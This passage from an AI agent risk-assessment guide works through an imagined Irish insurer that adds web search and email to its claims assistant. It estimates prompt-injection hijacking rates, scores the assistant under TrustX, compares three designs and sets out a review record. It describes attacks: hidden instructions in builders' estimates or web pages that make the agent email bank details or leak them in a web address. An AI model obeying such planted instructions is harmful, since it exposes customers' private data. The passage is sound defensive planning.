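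Suppose the agency changes its model four times a year and two of its tools change each quarter. It would have 12 targeted reviews a year, which would take six working days at half a day each, plus a full review or two. That is a lot for a small business, but the agency can reduce the work by using fewer outside tools or skipping some model releases. A newer model may be better at resisting hostile emails, so the agency should at least read what the developer has published about each release. If it still can't manage the reviews, it should cut the assistant's access until it can.

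## A worked classification of an insurer's assistant

Suppose a home insurer in Ireland has an assistant that answers its staff's questions about claims. A claims handler might open a file and ask whether the customer has claimed for the same roof before. The assistant runs on a closed network and can read only the file the handler has open. The insurer now wants it to email customers and to search the web for storm records and the prices of stolen goods. The word "assumed" marks each made-up figure about this imaginary company's work.

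### What the assistant can reach

A claim file contains the customer's address and bank details, photographs of valuables and sometimes the dates when the house is empty. It also contains documents from customers and builders. The six inventory questions get these answers before and after the change:

| Question | Isolated assistant | With web search and email |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | The open claim file | The open claim file and any public web page |
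| What can it write or trigger? | Answers on the handler's screen | Answers, web requests, and emails to any address |
| Whose credentials does it use? | A read-only account for claim files | That account, a search account and the claims team's mailbox |
| Can outsiders write any of the content? | Yes, customers and builders | Yes, customers, builders and anyone who publishes a page |
| Does it have an outbound path? | None that a tester could find | Search terms, web addresses and emails |
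| Can somebody undo its effects? | Nothing to undo | Not once a request or email has gone |

The isolated assistant already reads text written by strangers. A builder could hide an instruction in a repair estimate, but the worst result would be a wrong answer on a handler's screen. Once the assistant can send email, such an instruction could make it send the customer's bank details to the builder, even if it never opens a web page.

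Criminals have started to try this kind of attack. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000 that the security company Sublime Security saw on 22 October. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and looked like ordinary fraud, but they also carried instructions for email-reading agents in tiny white text that a person wouldn't see.

### Sorting the change and finding the rules

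With either new tool, the assistant could send a customer's file to a stranger, which it couldn't do when it was isolated. Under the change table, the insurer therefore needs a full review before it turns on either one.

The compliance officer then has at least four sets of rules to check:

- **The EU AI Act.** Answering questions about home insurance claims isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but pricing life or health insurance is. The insurer may also have to tell customers that an AI system is writing to them.
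- **Data protection law.** A search for a customer's name gives that name to the search company.
- **Insurance regulation.** Rules on handling claims and writing to customers differ between countries, and they could affect this assistant more than the AI Act does.
- **The model developer's usage policy.** It may require a qualified person to review decisions about claims.

### How often a web page might hijack the assistant

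A simple estimate needs four numbers, all assumed:

| Assumed number | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks a day | 400 |
| Web pages the assistant reads for each task | 5 |
| Share of those pages with a hostile instruction | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of hostile instructions that succeed | 2% |

The assistant would read 400 × 5 × 365 = 730,000 pages a year. If 1 page in 100,000 is hostile, it would read 7.3 hostile pages a year. If 2% of those succeed, the insurer should expect 0.146 hijackings a year, or about one every seven years. But if 1 page in 1,000 is hostile, the insurer should expect 14.6 hijackings a year at the same success rate.

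The insurer can count tasks and pages in a short trial. For the attack success rate, it has to rely on published tests, which give a wide range. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark that builds on this competition, and reports that attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time at least once in 15 attempts.

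Anthropic's browser test is closer to what the insurer plans. In it, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards and none with the company's strongest ones. Dividing three by the test's 129 scenarios, as before, suggests that the attacker might still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios. Anthropic reports similar or better results for Opus 5.5, which followed in September. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives averages of 2.94% to 3.77% for three OpenAI models, and warns that such figures aren't the probability of a real breach. So 2% is a reasonable guess, though it could easily be ten times too high.

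The share of hostile pages is much harder to estimate. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. This is close to the assumed figure, but it is a minimum, because they searched for known phrases and would have missed disguised ones.

However, most of the instructions found would do the insurer little harm. Many were commands for AI systems to produce random numbers or leave the site's content alone. Only ten pages in the whole collection, which included some from other sources, had instructions meant to steal information. Even if all ten had been among the 1.2 billion pages, they would make up 1 in 120 million, and the insurer's assistant would read one about once in 164 years.

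The assistant won't read a random sample of the web, though. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions more often on less popular sites, which a handler may well need when checking a small building firm. A fraudster can also steer the assistant to a particular page by naming a fake builder on a claim form. Attacks are also increasing. Google scanned several versions of the same web archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were crude, but at that rate their number would triple in a year.

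The table shows how the estimate changes with the two uncertain numbers.

| Share of pages that are hostile | If 0.2% succeed | If 2% succeed | If 8.5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 120 million | Once in 82,000 years | Once in 8,200 years | Once in 1,900 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | Once in 68 years | Once in 7 years | Once in 19 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 a year | 14.6 a year | 62 a year |

The success rate changes the result by a factor of about 40, while the share of hostile pages changes it by a factor of 120,000. The share of hostile pages is also the number the insurer knows least about, so a more precise test of the model would hardly help.

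A trial of the search tool would help more. For a month, the insurer could let the assistant search the web with no access to claim files or email, and scan all 60,000 pages it reads. If the scan found nothing hostile, the insurer could be fairly confident that the share of hostile pages was below 1 in 20,000, which would mean fewer than 0.73 hijackings a year at a 2% success rate. That would make a rate of 14.6 a year look very unlikely, but it wouldn't confirm a rate of one in seven years. The scan could miss disguised instructions, and fraudsters may not target the assistant until they know it can send email.

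Hijackings may also happen in clusters. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, points out that an attacker has to poison a page only once to affect every agent that reads it later. After a storm, hundreds of the insurer's tasks might use the same weather page. An average of 0.146 hijackings a year could mean one every seven years, or ten in one week and then none for 68 years.

### Scoring the assistant before and after

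The insurer uses TrustX to assign a class. Its assessor gives these scores:

| Dimension | Isolated | Connected | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | It acts by itself, though a handler can step in |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 2 | It searches, reads and then writes |
| Action authority | 1 | 2 | It creates emails |
| System reach | 1 | 3 | It uses other companies' websites |
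| Blast radius | 1 | 3 | Its emails go to the public |
| Persistence | 2 | 2 | |
| Reversibility | 1 | 3 | Nobody can take back a sent email |
| Control authority | 1 | 1 | |
| Data sensitivity | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | 2 | It can combine a claim file with public information |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 3 | Data can leave in emails and web requests |
| Total | 14 or 15 | 26 or 27 | |

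If the assessor treats the claim files as confidential, the files score 2. The isolated assistant is then medium risk, and the new tools move it to high. If the assessor treats the files as regulated data, they score 3. A single 3 is enough for the high class, so the assistant is high risk both before and after it gains the tools. Either reading is defensible, because data protection law covers the files, but an assessor might reserve the word "regulated" for data such as medical records.

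Liu and colleagues recommend outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators for high-risk agents, and suggest that these agents may need board approval. Suppose the insurer's board approved the isolated assistant as a high-risk agent. If the insurer then adds web search and email, a manager can truthfully tell the board that the assistant's class hasn't changed, even though it now scores 3 on five dimensions instead of one.

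Rating complete scenarios, as recommended earlier, can have the same problem. A wrong answer that leads a handler to refuse a valid claim might rate moderate, and so might a leak of one customer's bank details. The class would then be moderate both before and after the change in access, even though the leak used to be impossible. So the insurer should review an agent whenever its access changes, even if its class stays the same, and keep the scores and scenarios behind each class so that a reviewer can compare them.

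### Three designs

The insurer considers three ways to build the connected assistant:

- **One agent** has the claim files, the web and email.
- **One agent with approval** has the same access, but a handler approves each email.
- **Two agents** divide the work. A claims agent reads the files and sends emails but can't open web pages. A research agent searches the web but can't see the files. They communicate through a form with fixed choices. The claims agent can ask for the wind speed in a county on a given date, the price of an item on a list, or whether a builder is registered. The research agent can reply only with a number, "yes" or "no".

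Comparing them requires more assumptions. If the assistant reads one outsider's document per task, and these documents are hostile as often as web pages are, there are 0.029 hijackings a year. If it sends 150 emails a day and one in 5,000 goes to the wrong person, about 11 go astray each year. The other assumptions are that half of hijacked agents would send data out by email and half in a web address, that handlers stop half of the bad emails they see, and that one in 100 hijackings of the research agent gets past the form and reaches the claims agent.

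| Design | Web page causes a leak | Document causes a leak | Emails to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Once in 7 years | Once in 34 years | 11 a year |
| One agent with approval | Once in 9 years | Once in 46 years | 5 or 6 a year |
| Two agents | Once in 685 years | Once in 34 years | 11 a year |

Approval gives little protection against hostile web pages, because the agent can still put a customer's bank details in a web address and open it without a handler's approval. Even if handlers caught every bad email, the estimate would improve only from once in seven years to once in 14. If an attacker knew about the approval step, it would return to once in seven, because the attacker would always use a web address.

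*Silent Egress* (2026) tested this kind of leak on a small open model. In its basic tests, pages with planted instructions made the model contact the attacker's server in 88% to 89% of runs. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. Current commercial models resist planted instructions much better, so the insurer shouldn't use the 88% as an estimate for its own assistant. The harmless runs suggest that a request to an unfamiliar server is a useful warning sign, and a program could block such requests.

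The assumption that handlers stop half of the bad emails may also be too optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, about 14% of testers refused the dangerous command. If handlers stopped bad emails at that rate, requiring their approval would barely change the estimate. The insurer has some advantages, since the assumed 30 handlers would each approve only about five emails a day and could see the recipient's name next to the customer's.

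Splitting the work between two agents does far more to prevent leaks through web pages, because the agent that reads the page has no claim file to leak. The estimate of once in 685 years is only rough, however, because it depends on a guess that one hijacking in 100 gets past the form. The insurer can test that guess by planting 300 instructions in web pages. If none gets past the form, the rate is probably below 1%. But if a programmer later adds a box for "other notes" to the form, the estimate could go back to once in seven years.

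A hijacked research agent can still give a false answer. A fraudster's page might make it report that a €200 watch costs €2,000, and the insurer would overpay the claim. This could happen as often as web pages hijack the agent, about once in seven years, but the insurer would lose only money.

Having two agents does not reduce the number of emails sent to the wrong person. There are 11 of these a year, 75 times the expected number of hijackings of the single agent, and each can expose a customer's file as a hijacking can. An insurer that addressed only prompt injection would miss the more common problem, unless the proportion of web pages that are hostile turned out to be closer to 1 in 1,000.

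The insurer therefore chooses two agents and adds two controls. The first is that the email tool takes the address from the open claim, so the claims agent can't choose the recipient. About one email a year would still be misdirected (an assumed figure), for instance because a handler opened the wrong claim. This control also prevents text in a builder's estimate from making the agent email a stranger, but the text could still make it send the customer false payment details. The second control is therefore that a handler approves any email that mentions a payment or has an attachment.

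All three designs are in the high class. TrustX gives a group of agents the class of its riskiest member, and the research agent scores 3 for system reach by itself. A reviewer who looked only at the class would give the insurer no credit for the safer design, so the record also lists the residual risks.

### The record

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claims agent and research agent, with the model versions, tool lists and settings attached |
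| Baseline | The isolated claims assistant |
| Change | Adds web search and email to customers |
| Review | Full, because the new tools can send a customer's file to an outsider |
| Access | The claims agent reads one open file and emails the address on it. The research agent reads public web pages. Only the fixed form connects them |
| Rules | Not a high-risk use under the AI Act. Customers learn from each email that an AI system wrote it. Lawyer's advice on data protection, insurance rules and the developer's policy attached |
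| Class | High under TrustX, treating claim files as regulated data. The baseline was also high, but the number of dimensions that score 3 has risen from one to five |
| Inherent risk, as one agent without controls | Web page leaks a file: moderate harm, once in 7 years. Document leaks a file: moderate harm, once in 34 years. Email goes to the wrong person: moderate harm, 11 a year |
| Controls | Separate agents and accounts, a fixed form, a firewall that keeps the claims agent off the web, addresses taken from the claim, approval of emails with payments or attachments, and a shutdown switch |
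| Residual risk | Web page leaks a file: moderate harm, less than once in 100 years if the form holds. Document causes a false payment email: moderate harm, once in 68 years if handlers stop half. Email goes to the wrong person: moderate harm, about one a year. Web page causes a false price: low harm, once in 7 years |
| Least certain number | The share of hostile pages, assumed to be 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, the risks from web pages would be 100 times as frequent |
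| Evidence required before launch | A month's scan of web pages, 300 planted instructions with none crossing the form, a failed attempt to reach the web from the claims agent, 3,000 trial emails, and a shutdown drill |
| Not allowed under this approval | Payments, decisions to refuse a claim, or free text between the agents |
| Review again | After any new tool, model or change to the form, after any leak or near miss, and in six months |
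| Decision | Approve for 10% of claims for the first month, then for all claims if no serious error occurs |
| Signature | Name, role and date, from a reviewer who neither built the system nor gains from its launch |
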